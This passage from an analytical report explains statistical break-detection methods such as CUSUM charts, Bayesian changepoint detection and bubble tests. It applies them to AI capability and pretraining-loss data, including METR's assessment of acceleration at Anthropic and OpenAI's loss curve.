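Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the method in 1998 to several breaks at unknown dates. A computer calculates the squared errors for every possible segment and finds the best way to divide the data with one break, two breaks and so on. The analyst then has to decide how many breaks to accept. One common guide is the *Bayesian information criterion* (BIC), which charges for every extra parameter:

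BIC = n ln(S/n) + p ln n

The analyst selects the version with the lowest BIC. In the example, the break adds three parameters: a second level, a second slope and the break date. It lowers the first term of the BIC by 24 ln(150/100), or 9.7, and raises the second by 3 ln 24, or 9.5. The two versions therefore have almost the same BIC, although the Chow test with a date chosen in advance had supported a break.

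The penalty is harder to overcome with little data. With 24 readings, adding a break has to cut the squared error by about a third, and with thirteen, the number of record-setting models behind Epoch AI's September trend line, it has to cut it by about 45%. Analysts also usually require each segment to contain at least 15% of the readings, or about four of the 24, so the method can't find a break that is only two quarters old, though it is good for establishing what happened a year or two ago.

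### Watching with a running total

A *CUSUM* chart (short for "cumulative sum") suits data that arrive one reading at a time. The British statistician E. S. Page introduced it in 1954 for industrial inspection. The monitor subtracts a *reference value* K from each reading, adds the result to a running total, and raises an alarm when the total passes a *threshold* H. If z is the latest gain, measured in standard deviations from its old average, the total after quarter n is

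C_n = max(0, C_n−1 + z_n − K)

Ordinary readings pull the total down, but never below zero, so a slow year can't build up a credit that hides a later acceleration.

Suppose quarterly gains are independent, with a mean of 3.5 points and a standard deviation of 2, and the monitor wants to catch a rise in the mean to 7. That rise is 1.75 standard deviations, and K is usually set to half of it, 0.875. Any gain above 5.25 points then increases the total.

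| Quarter | Gain | z − K | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | −0.625 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 3 | 8 | 1.375 | 1.75 |
| 4 | 5 | −0.125 | 1.625 |
| 5 | 9 | 1.875 | 3.5 |

A monitor with a threshold of 1 would raise the alarm in the third quarter, and one with a threshold of 2 would raise it in the fifth. No single reading in the table is large enough to pass the higher threshold on its own.

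To choose between thresholds, the monitor needs to know how often each would give a false alarm. *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of the CUSUM chart* (2024) relies on an approximation by the statistician David Siegmund, mainly because it is simple. The average number of quarters until an alarm is roughly

N = (e^(−2Δb) + 2Δb − 1) / (2Δ²), where b = H + 1.166

and Δ is the average amount that each quarter adds before the floor at zero applies. While the old pace continues, Δ is −0.875 and N is the average time to a false alarm. Once the pace has doubled, Δ is +0.875 and N is the average delay.

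| Threshold (standard deviations) | Average delay | Average time to a false alarm | Chance of a false alarm within five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 quarters | 26 quarters | 54% |
| 2 | 3.0 quarters | 162 quarters | 12% |
| 3 | 4.1 quarters | 952 quarters | 2% |

Each step up in the threshold adds about three months to the detection delay and makes false alarms about six times rarer. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) derives the general result that the time to a false alarm grows exponentially with the threshold, while the delay grows only in proportion to it. For monitoring AI progress, a threshold of 2 seems a reasonable compromise, with a delay of nine months and a false alarm about every forty years.

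The delays in the table assume that the total is zero when the pace changes, which is the worst case for a CUSUM chart. According to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, no method with a given false alarm rate has the shortest delay for every possible date of change, so Lorden proposed judging methods by their worst case.

The delay also grows as the new pace gets closer to the old one. *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) gives a formal bound for this relation. If the mean gain rose by half, to 5.25 points, the average quarter would add nothing to the total, so only random variation could push the total over the threshold of 2. That would take about ten quarters.

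### How noisy levels upset the calculation

The CUSUM figures depend on conditions that AI data don't meet, such as a known average gain before the break. If the monitor assumed an average of 3.5 points a quarter but the true average was 4.5, a threshold of 2 would give a false alarm every 26 quarters instead of every 162. An average of four quarterly gains has a typical error of 1 point, so a monitor with only a year of history could easily be that far off.

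Another condition is that the gains are independent, but testers calculate each gain by subtracting the previous level of the index from the current one. If a lucky score puts the level 2 points too high this quarter, this quarter's gain is 2 points too high and the next is 2 points too low. When all the variation comes from errors of this kind, neighbouring gains have a correlation of −0.5. Because the errors cancel instead of building up, a threshold of 2 gives a false alarm only about every 480 quarters. That is a third as often as the designer intended, so a lower threshold would do.

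Lasting errors have the opposite effect, making false alarms come sooner than the formula predicts. For example, if a new group of benchmarks happens to favour this year's models, several measured gains in a row may be too high. A monitor usually can't tell in advance which effect will be stronger.

The noise may also be larger than the example assumes. A typical error of 2 points in the level, about right for the ECI, would by itself give the quarterly gains a standard deviation of 2.8 points. A quarter with no new record also shows a gain of zero, and the next record can then include two quarters of progress. A monitor can simulate data with all these problems and use the simulations, instead of the formula, to set the threshold.

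### A probability for every possible break date

A CUSUM chart gives a yes or no. Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, described a method that gives a probability instead. It tracks the *run length*, the number of readings since the last change, and keeps a probability for every value the run length could have. The user supplies a *hazard rate*, the chance of a change at any given step. When a new reading arrives, the computer goes through these steps:

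1. For each possible run length, it calculates how probable the new reading was, given only the readings since that supposed change.
2. It multiplies each run length's probability by that figure, which favours the run lengths that predicted the reading well.
3. It moves a share equal to the hazard rate to a run length of zero, for the chance that a new run starts now, and lengthens all the other runs by one.
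4. It rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one, and updates each run's estimate of the average.

Suppose the monitor expects a change about once every five years, so the hazard rate is 5% a quarter. Gains in the old regime have a mean of 3.5 and a standard deviation of 2, as before. The monitor doesn't know what the mean would be after a change, but guesses 5, give or take 3. Then a gain of 8 arrives. Its probability density is 0.0159 under the old regime and 0.0783 under a new one, so the probability that the pace has just changed is

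0.05 × 0.0783 / (0.05 × 0.0783 + 0.95 × 0.0159) = 21%

A gain of 7 in the next quarter raises the probability of a recent change to 52%, and a gain of 8 after that raises it to 91%. With a hazard rate of 1%, the same gains would give probabilities of 5%, 17% and 66%. The hazard rate strongly affects the probability when there are only a few readings, so the monitor should publish the rate with the result.

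Adams and MacKay tried the method on daily returns of the Dow Jones share index from 1972 to 1975, on a century of British coal-mining disasters, and on 4,050 measurements from the drilling of a well. In the well data, the breaks it found matched the visible jumps between layers of rock. With thousands of readings, the data soon outweigh the hazard rate, but nobody monitoring AI has that many. The method also discards all information about the old regime when a new one begins. That may be too drastic for AI, where the next pace of progress is probably related to the last.

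*Regime-switching* models assume instead that the same few states keep returning. In 1989 the economist James Hamilton modelled the American economy as switching between two states, one in which it grows by about 1.2% a quarter and one in which it shrinks by about 0.4%. Each state has a fixed probability of continuing. After each new growth figure, the model updates the probability of being in each state. Both states have occurred many times, so the model can use past data to estimate how the economy behaves in a recession.

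A regime-switching model with a fast and a slow state might be plausible for AI, but nobody has seen progress switch between them often enough to estimate the model well. A future acceleration might also be faster than any state in the data. The Adams and MacKay method is better for detecting a rate of progress not seen before, though regime switching would become useful if AI progress turned out to come in repeated bursts.

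### Tests for bubbles

The methods so far look for a change from one steady pace to another. Financial economists have developed tests for runaway growth, in which a price rises faster because it is already high. The basic regression is

Δy_t = α + βy_t−1 + e_t

where Δy_t is the latest change in the series and y_t−1 is its previous level. If β is zero, the series wanders without any tendency to feed on itself. If β is above zero, the growth increases with the level, and economists call the series *explosive*.

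This test can miss a bubble that grew and burst within the sample, because the crash pulls the estimate of β back down. In *Testing for Multiple Bubbles 1*, Phillips, Shi and Yu (2013) therefore ran the regression on every stretch of data above a minimum length and kept the strongest result. To date the start of a bubble, they tested all the stretches ending in each month and marked the first month in which the strongest result passed a critical value.

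They applied the test to the S&P 500's price-to-dividend ratio from 1871 to 2010, a span of 1,680 months, with a minimum stretch of 36 months. The test identified the booms before the crashes of 1929 and 1987 and the dot-com bubble, among others. A CUSUM procedure on the same data missed 1987 and 2008 because earlier bubbles had inflated its estimate of normal variation, making later ones look less unusual.

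The test's record is less impressive for 2008. The episode that Phillips and colleagues label the subprime crisis runs from October 2008 to April 2009, which covers the crash rather than the boom that led to it. The test can react to a collapse as well as a rise, so an alarm alone doesn't show which is happening.

Official economists use the method too. In March 2022, Coulter, Grossman and colleagues warned in *Real-time market monitoring finds signs of brewing U.S. housing bubble*, published on the website of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, that American house prices had shown signs of exuberance for more than five quarters, based on data that ended in the third quarter of 2021. Martínez García and Pavlidis later used households' forecasting errors to date the same episode in *Bubble thought*, and found that the exuberance had faded by September 2021. On that dating, the warning came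 about six months after the exuberance ended, though still a few months before house price growth began to slow. Much of the delay came from waiting for data and publishing the result, and a better test would not have shortened those steps.

Sarkar and Wells (2026) show in *Is There an AI Bubble?* that the standard procedure can also mistake a period of higher price volatility for explosive growth, and that it flags too many AI-related shares. Their corrected version flags fewer and dates Nvidia's explosive episode to January to August 2024. Capability scores could have the same problem, since an index gets noisier when the best models saturate its benchmarks.

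Applying the test to capabilities instead of prices creates new problems. A time horizon measured in hours grows explosively even when its doubling time stays the same, so the test would raise an alarm about the ordinary trend. If the test used the logarithm of the time horizon, an alarm would at least mean that the doubling time was shrinking. But the test usually assumes a series with almost no steady trend, and AI measures have a strong one. Skrobotov (2022), in *Testing for explosive bubbles*, also reports that a break in a series' average growth can make the test find explosiveness that isn't there. A monitor could therefore mistake a simple change in slope for runaway growth, and telling those two apart matters most. The test also needs a stretch of at least 36 readings, which would take nine years to collect at one reading a quarter.

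### Sornette's log-periodic model

The physicist Didier Sornette has tried to forecast when a bubble will end. His model describes the logarithm of a price as

ln P = A + B(t_c − t)^m + C(t_c − t)^m cos(ω ln(t_c − t) + φ)

where t_c is the critical time at which the growth can't continue. With B negative and m between 0 and 1, the second term makes the price rise ever more steeply as t_c approaches. The third adds waves that get shorter and shorter. If ω is 7, each wave lasts about 40% as long as the one before. The idea is that traders imitate one another, which drives the price up, and that their alternating waves of confidence and doubt come faster as the end nears.

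Sornette, Woodard and colleagues tested the model publicly in *The Financial Bubble Experiment* (2009). They sealed forecasts for four assets and published digital fingerprints of the files, so that nobody could alter them unnoticed. When they opened the files in May 2010, they judged that Brazilian shares and gold had changed regime within the forecast period. A European bond index had done so just before the forecast, and cotton showed no clear change. Sealing the forecasts was an excellent precaution, but the group scored them itself and had not defined success precisely beforehand. Even a mild slowdown could count as a change of regime, so it is hard to tell whether two correct forecasts out of four is better than chance.

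Critics had raised that problem in the 1990s. *Are Financial Crashes Predictable?* disclosed an earlier log-periodic forecast of a crash in Japanese government bonds in 1995 and described it as a failure. Anders Johansen, one of Sornette's co-authors, objected that the bonds had fallen, though smoothly. *Reply to Johansen's comment* argued that the model's mathematics describes a sudden break, not a smooth fall.

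The critical time is also very hard to estimate. Brée, Challet and Peirano (2010), in *Prediction accuracy and sloppiness of log-periodic functions*, generated artificial prices from the model, added realistic noise, and fitted the model to them. The typical error in the critical time was about half the time remaining. If such a fit to AI data put the critical time two years away, the 95% range would run from today to four years from now, even if the model were exactly right.

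Sornette and Johansen accept in *Significance of log-periodic precursors to financial crashes* that the steepening curve alone is very sensitive to noise, but argue that the waves improve the estimate because the fit can lock on to them. That helps only if the waves are real. In *When Is Log-Periodic Power-Law Analysis Useful for Predicting Network Collapse?*, Jeevanige, Ashrafi and Sudharshan (2026) fitted the model to smooth curves without any waves, and it still explained more than 99% of the variation. In twelve simulated network failures with no built-in waves, the method gave no reliable warning. A program trained on labelled examples of earlier failures caught all twelve, but there are no earlier AI take-offs to train on.

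In *Not Sigmoids, Not Exponentials*, mattrunchey proposes a log-periodic model for METR's time horizons because it commits a forecaster to a date that can turn out wrong, but concedes that the series is too short to estimate the model's seven parameters. For now, a log-periodic forecast of AI progress would deserve almost no weight.

### Testing for a "jolt"

In *Jolting Technologies*, Orban (2025) proposes a test specifically for AI that checks whether acceleration is itself increasing. If C is a measure of capability, its first derivative is the speed of progress, its second is the acceleration, and its third is what Orban calls the jolt. The analyst smooths the data, fits a flexible curve, calculates the third derivative, and checks whether it stays above zero by more than chance would explain.

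Orban tested a detector only on simulated data. It found 95% of true jolts at low noise and 85% at high noise, with false positive rates of 5% and 15% respectively. Orban leaves tests on real AI data for later work and recommends using benchmarks with at least five years of history.

A positive third derivative does not show that growth is faster than exponential, because plain exponential growth, C = e^(kt), has the third derivative k³e^(kt), which is always positive. Orban acknowledges that shrinking doubling times require a stronger condition. A simpler test would be to check whether the second derivative of the logarithm of the time horizon is positive, which happens exactly when the doubling time is shrinking.

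The demand for five years of data is reasonable because each derivative magnifies noise. If separate readings have an error of σ, the change between two of them has an error of 1.4σ, the change in that change has an error of 2.4σ, and the third difference has an error of 4.5σ. With quarterly readings that have a typical error of 2 points, extending the series from two years to five cuts the error in the third derivative from about 20 points per year cubed to about 1. A jolt of 20 would add 40 points a year to the speed of progress within two years, so the shorter series could miss a change that large. Few AI benchmarks stay useful for five years, so the test would probably have to use a capability index, whose scale is open to doubt.

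### How often technologies have jumped

All of these methods depend on how probable a break was before looking at the data, and the Adams and MacKay method includes that probability as an explicit setting. One way to estimate it is to look at history. The research project AI Impacts (2015, last updated 2021) searched for *discontinuities*, sudden jumps that it measured in years of progress at the earlier rate. It found ten events that clearly represented more than a century of progress on some measure, and 53 that were smaller or less certain. Nuclear weapons represented about 7,000 years of progress in explosive energy per unit of weight, and the first transatlantic telegraph cable about 2,000 years in message speed.

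AI Impacts checked 38 measures and found at least one large, robust discontinuity in 12 of them. That share probably overstates how common such discontinuities are, and the researchers call it a loose upper bound, because they mostly chose cases that looked likely to contain one. The study's two AI cases were the ratings of chess programs from 1984 to 2018 and AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system that set off the boom in neural networks. Neither had a jump equal to even ten years of progress at the previous rate.

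Researchers disagree about how to apply historical rates of discontinuity to AI. An informal review of fifty technologies found that roughly a quarter had a big discontinuity, and its author thought the 5% that others were using for AI was too low. One reply was that a quarter is the chance of a jump at some point in a technology's whole history, while the 5% referred to a jump around the time AI reaches human level. Several of the examples were also first appearances, such as the first aeroplane, or rapid growth in the use of something, such as petroleum. Big jumps should be rarer in a field like AI, where many well-funded people are already looking for improvements. That argument seems right for easy improvements that everyone has overlooked, but it is weaker if AI itself starts searching for them.

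The counts also cover much larger jumps than most monitors are looking for. At 14 points a year, even a ten-year discontinuity would be a jump of 140 points on the ECI, while Claude Fable 5.2 was 6 points above trend. The study's slope changes are more relevant to AI. Airspeed records rose by 16 miles per hour a year until a jump in 1956 and by 129 afterwards. The highest temperature at which a material superconducts rose by 0.41 degrees a year before a jump in 1987 and by 5.7 afterwards. After the printing press, the doubling time of book production fell from 104 years to 43. These cases are too few and too carefully chosen to show how often this happens, but they are a reason to watch the slope after any large jump.

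### Breaks that no test can foresee

All these tests need at least one measurement from after the break, except the log-periodic model, which is meant to predict the end of a trend in advance but has a poor record of doing so. No analysis of earlier explosives could have predicted the atomic bomb, because it relied on physics that no earlier explosive had used. Similarly, data on released models cannot reveal a new training method that none of them used, or a much stronger model that a company keeps private.

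Outsiders can sometimes see the causes of a break in the trend before its results. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. For AI, the comparable signs include an unusually large data centre coming into use, a sudden silence about a line of research, a drop in pretraining loss, or a rise in the share of research that AI does. The most direct evidence would be the regular internal scores that Cotra wants companies to publish.

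A monitor can include such evidence in the break test by adjusting the hazard rate. Suppose the monitor learns that a company has finished a training run ten times larger than any before, and raises the chance of a change this quarter from 5% to 15%. With the single 8-point gain from the earlier example, the probability of a break is then 47% instead of 21%. The 15% figure is a judgment, and the monitor should write it down before the score arrives.

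Tracking inputs will still miss some breaks, because an algorithmic idea can come from a few people with ordinary equipment. Outsiders can count chips, but they would learn of such an idea only from the company that had it or from the next model's scores.

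## What break tests have found in AI data

Researchers have reported breaks in three kinds of AI data: public benchmark scores in 2024, Anthropic's internal scores in late 2025, and OpenAI's pretraining loss in early 2026. In each case progress seemed to speed up. A paper from February 2026 argued that progress was slowing, but later scores contradicted this.

### The speed-up of 2024

Epoch AI looked for a change of slope in the record ECI scores through December 2025 and dated the 90% acceleration to April 2024. The 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons came in October 2024.

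A 40% rise in speed would shorten a doubling time of seven months to five. METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months implies a rise of more than 90%, so either the 40% estimate was too low or the growth of time horizons has sped up again since. METR also added many longer tasks in the meantime, which makes the figures hard to compare.

The April date is odd, because OpenAI didn't release the first reasoning model until September 2024. Part of the gap may come from the shape of the fitted line. Suppose the index rose 6 points a year until September 2024, jumped by 3 points when reasoning models arrived, and then rose 14 points a year. Extended backwards, the new line gets closer to the old one by 8 points a year, so the two meet 3/8 of a year earlier, at the end of April. Although nothing happened then, a fitted line that can bend but can't jump would have its corner near that point.

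Reinforcement learning may also have started to improve models before anyone sold a "reasoning model". Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, was so good at software engineering that some people suspected Anthropic had trained it with reinforcement learning.

The scores from that period are also too uncertain to identify the month of a bend. In Epoch's dataset, GPT-4 scores 125.8, with an interval from 115 to 133. Almost a year later, in February 2024, Claude 3 Opus raised the record only slightly, to 126.6. Gemini 1.5 Pro raised it to 132.3 in May, but with an interval from 125 to 134. Moving a few of these scores within their intervals could easily shift the estimated break by several months.

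The time-horizon break raises a different doubt, because it came around when models were leaving Fithian's easy range of about 2 to 30 minutes. The longest horizon was about 40 minutes in January 2025. On Fithian's account, growth should then have slowed, but it sped up, so correcting for the easy range would probably make the break larger.

### Eight curves tested on later data

In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026), Epoch AI judged curves by how well they predicted later data rather than how well they fitted the past.

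The study used four measures of capability: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of several mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. It fitted eight curves to each measure. The simplest was a single straight line. A second used separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and a third was a single line that could bend. The other five accelerated smoothly, ranging from a line with a slight upward curve to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a definite date.

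For the ECI, Epoch first fitted all eight curves to the models released up to June 2024, used them to predict the scores of later models, and recorded the typical error over the next six months. It then added one model at a time, repeating these steps until it had used all the data. The curve with the lowest average error ranked first. Epoch also removed single readings, or short stretches of the daily data, to see whether a different curve would then rank first.

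Three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Across them, separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best. Reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. But several other accelerating curves did about as well on each individual measure, so the study could not determine the growth rate. This matters for forecasts because the two straight lines imply that progress sped up once and then held a steady pace, while the smooth curves imply that it is still speeding up.

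On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code on this benchmark and can't use outside tools. Developers have not focused their recent reinforcement learning on this kind of work, which may explain the difference. The WeirdML data also include only about a year of models from before the reasoning era, so the break test could have missed a real acceleration.

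Testing on later data doesn't remove hindsight completely. Epoch chose its eight curves after seeing how 2024 and 2025 had turned out, and nobody in September 2024 could have known that OpenAI's new model would be the first point on a separate line. The label "reasoning" also covers several changes that came within a few months of each other, and the data can't separate their effects. Companies did more reinforcement learning, used more computing power for each answer, and trained models to write out their reasoning.

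OpenAI's loss figures, published much later, help identify the cause of the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that pretraining loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. Yet GPT-5.2 scores 152 on the ECI, 26 points above GPT-4. Almost all of OpenAI's progress in that period must therefore have come after pretraining, which is consistent with reinforcement learning and longer reasoning being the cause.

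### An S-curve that bent too early

In February 2026, Ge and colleagues fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons. An S-curve rises faster and faster until its *inflection*, then more and more slowly as it approaches a ceiling. They put the inflection in June 2025, which would mean the fastest growth was already over.

A standard S-curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. The longest time horizon in the summer of 2025 was about two hours, so a curve with its inflection in June would level off at around four hours. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, published the same month as the paper, was about 12 hours, and even the lower bound of its wide confidence interval was 5.3 hours. By November 2026, the best public models had reached about 40 hours.

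The ECI shows no slowdown either. The record score rose by about 23 points in the 17 months before June 2025 and by about 25 in the 17 months after. The highest score, 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, exceeded what Bogaart and colleagues expected from the earlier trend for reasoning models.

These data are evidence against an inflection in 2025 but can't rule out a later one. The early part of an S-curve looks almost exactly like exponential growth, and its ceiling has little effect on the data until growth begins to slow. If an S-curve is fitted to a series that is still accelerating, the estimated inflection date will therefore move whenever a new model is added.

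### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR studied Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its assessment on 5 November. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

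The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the capability index. According to a Korean summary, *METR의 Anthropic 내부 AI R&D 가속 평가* (2026), the index rose 15 points a year before October 2025 and 29 points a year afterwards, or 1.9 times as fast. The 95% confidence interval for that ratio is 1.5 to 2.8, which would mean roughly 22 to 42 points a year if the old slope was exactly 15.

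That interval reflects only chance errors within one version of the analysis. When METR varied its choices about the data and the fit, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising.

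When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. The first explanation would weaken the finding, while the second would mainly affect comparisons between companies.

METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the current acceleration, which on the simplest reading means 11 of the 14 extra points a year. Tadepalli's lower estimate implies fewer than 7. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, but this doesn't settle the disagreement, because Tadepalli's calculation concerns the computing available for experiments.

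METR also thought causes other than AI had probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher quoted in the assessment favoured such a cause, but the company redacted it. Two of the eleven researchers quoted mentioned hiring, and one of them called it the biggest factor. The 80% therefore describes the situation in October 2026 and may not explain how the speed-up began.

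Readers can check little of this themselves. METR lists what it saw but could not publish, including intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety before METR had reached any conclusion. One METR team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

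Some evidence suggests that METR's finding did not just reflect its expectations. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) Anthropic's figures also suggested an acceleration. In its public report in August, the company said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. The private version had a central estimate just below two, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its main indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

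### A jump with Mythos, or a faster pace

For much of 2026, the strongest public models in Anthropic's series belonged to Mythos, a new and larger family. Public scores alone could not distinguish a one-off jump due to Mythos from a faster pace of progress, but METR's internal data suggest the pace did increase. Unreleased models continued to score above the old trend, and Mowshowitz notes that including them raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9.

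A jump could still account for part of the rise. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph with a jump at Mythos followed by a smaller change in slope. With the Sonnet models excluded, the new slope was 1.63 times the old one. It was 1.69 times if the faster pace began ten weeks after an early version of Mythos, to give researchers time to use it.

The two readings predict almost the same scores so far. The table shows the rise each predicts since October 2025, assuming an old slope of 15 points a year and, for the second reading, a 6-point jump in February 2026.

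| Reading | Rise by October 2026 | Rise by October 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 15 points | 30 points |
| Slope rises to 29 in October 2025 | 29 points | 58 points |
| 6-point jump, then a slope 1.63 times as steep | 27 points | 52 points |

In October 2026 the two accelerating readings differ by less than 2 points, about the typical error of a single score. A year later they would differ by about 6 points, enough to tell them apart using scores from several models. Both readings require a faster slope, so the uncertainty about the jump affects the estimate of how much Anthropic has accelerated more than the conclusion that it has.

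Claude Opus 4.7 is some evidence for the jump. Anthropic released it after Mythos Preview, in the spring of 2026, and placed it only about 1 point above the pre-Mythos trend, compared with 5.8 points for Mythos Preview. If the whole company had been progressing at 29 points a year since October, one might expect even a smaller model to be further above that trend. However, the later Opus 5.5 came close to the Mythos trend. dprkay suspects that Opus models were catching up because Anthropic could train them on output from Mythos, and that the pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and only recently reached twice the old one.

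dprkay also allows that the apparent pattern may be noise that happens to match people's expectations. That possibility deserves some weight, because anyone who can choose which model families to include, where to put a jump, and how long to wait after it has many ways to produce a good fit.

Researchers also disagree about the cause. After METR's report came out, a comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, split the public index by company. The 2024 acceleration appears in OpenAI's models but not in Anthropic's. Progress in Anthropic's models accelerated in late 2025, by a similar factor of about two, and the ordinary ECI shows this without any internal data. Each company therefore seems to have sped up once. On this view, Anthropic may simply have adopted large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later, in which case AI assistance explains much less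 of the acceleration.

This account would help explain why the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes all developers, since OpenAI had already made the old trend steeper. But Anthropic released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, eight months before the estimated break, so the account holds only if the company did not greatly expand that training until towards the end of the year. Outsiders can't check this, because the details of reinforcement learning are among the information METR saw but mostly could not report.

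A training method that arrives late speeds up progress once, and its effect may weaken as the easier gains run out. If AI assistance caused the speedup, each better model could speed up progress again. The index alone can't distinguish the two causes after one year, because both produce a steeper line.

### The break in OpenAI's loss

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) released OpenAI's loss figures on 22 November and proposed that companies use such figures to set shared safety standards. *Perplexity* is e raised to the power of the loss, so "log-perplexity" is another name for the loss. OpenAI measured the loss on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training.

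Two days later, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a line with one bend to the data for 13 models. The bend came in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the bend and about 0.156 a year after it, or 7.1 times as fast. This means that the typical probability a model gave to the correct next token grew by about 2% a year before the bend and 17% a year after it. They left OpenAI's newest internal model out of the fit.

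The ratio depends heavily on the old slope, which was close to zero. Other fits to the data give ratios between four and ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a report from a Swedish news site. The steep part of the line also covers only about nine months and a handful of models. The claim that the loss has been falling much faster is therefore safer than the figure of seven.

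The break may be smaller than it looks, because OpenAI changed its *tokenizer*, the program that splits text into tokens, with GPT-4o in 2024. Mowshowitz passes on a concern that the published figures may not correct for this. If the new tokenizer put 3% more text into each token, a model that predicted the same text equally well would have a 3% higher loss per token, or about 0.027 at a loss of 0.9. The total fall before the break was about 0.09, so the change would have hidden a substantial part of the earlier progress. Correcting for it would raise the old slope to about 0.029 a year and lower the ratio from 7.1 to about 5.4. With tokens 10% longer, the ratio would be about 3.5.

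A tokenizer change in 2024 could have exaggerated the break but could hardly have created it, because the loss began to fall quickly almost two years later. The small test set is harder to rule out as a cause. OpenAI acknowledges that the sample is small, and Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Every model predicts the same text, so some of the errors cancel when we compare models. But a small sample of one company's code may be unusually easy for certain models, for example if their training data included more code in the same style. The simplest check would be to test the models on a second sample from another source.

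Even if the measurements are right, OpenAI may have been catching up. In *gw's Shortform*, another LessWrong thread, gw (2026) argues that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then solved the problem. In about March 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, described a new model as two years of research producing results at once. OpenAI could then have applied those results, along with a backlog of unused computing power, in a few larger training runs over five or six months. gw treats this as the default explanation and criticises METR for leaving it out.

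If the catch-up account is right, the average over the whole period is a better guide than the recent slope. From GPT-3.5 in 2022 to late 2026, the loss fell by about 0.2 in a little over four and a half years, or 0.044 a year. That is twice the old slope, while the recent slope of 0.156 a year is seven times the old one. The decline should also slow once OpenAI has used up the backlog, perhaps during 2027. If the loss kept falling at 0.156 a year, that would count against the catch-up account.

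After Kaplan published Anthropic's curve on 4 December, METR added to its post that Anthropic's loss also seemed to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. This may be partly because Anthropic's loss had continued to fall before 2026, while OpenAI's had been fairly flat. That pattern fits the catch-up account quite well, since a company that never fell behind would have a smaller break in its curve.

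### Why the indexes missed the break in loss

A break this large should also show up in other measures, such as ECI scores. GPT-4.5's loss was 0.028 lower than the original GPT-4o's, and its ECI score was 8.8 points higher. If ECI scores kept rising at that rate as loss fell, nine months at the new slope would add about 37 points. But the highest ECI score from any company rose by about 19 points between February and November 2026.

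METR also has its own capability index, the MCI, which Kinniment and colleagues describe in their 20 November update. Neither the MCI nor the ECI shows a break at the same time as loss, so METR thinks capabilities are improving rapidly but did not change pace in early 2026.

On 5 December, Kinniment, Shetty and Goodrich proposed an explanation in a short research note, which Techkoll summarises. They suggest that a model's benchmark results depend on how well it predicts text and how well it uses *output tokens*, the text it writes while working on a problem. A model that uses them well can check its steps, try another approach, and correct mistakes. The balance between predicting text and using output tokens has changed over time in OpenAI's models.

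Under this explanation, OpenAI's models improved in 2024 and 2025 mainly because they learned to use longer answers better, while their loss hardly changed, and in 2026 more of the improvement came from pretraining. Scores on both indexes could rise at much the same rate throughout, because both let models write as much as they need. Kaplan's observation that large-scale reinforcement learning raised capability but barely changed the loss fits the explanation for 2024 and 2025.

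The METR note presents the idea only as a possible explanation, and METR reviews its notes less thoroughly than its research reports. Giving old and new models the same small allowance of output tokens could test it. If the explanation is right, scores under that limit should follow the loss more closely and show a break in early 2026. If they don't, the loss on OpenAI's code may be a poor guide to general ability, or the indexes may be too noisy to detect the change.

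### How long the breaks took to report

The table compares each estimated break with the first public report of it. The dates are approximate. The ECI date is the earliest possible, because the dataset includes a model released on 17 December 2025.

| Data | Estimated break | First public report | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizons | October 2024 | March 2025, as a tentative sign | 5 months |
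| ECI | April 2024 | December 2025 | 20 months |
| Anthropic's AECI | October 2025 | November 2026 | 13 months |
| OpenAI's loss | February 2026 | November 2026 | 9 months |

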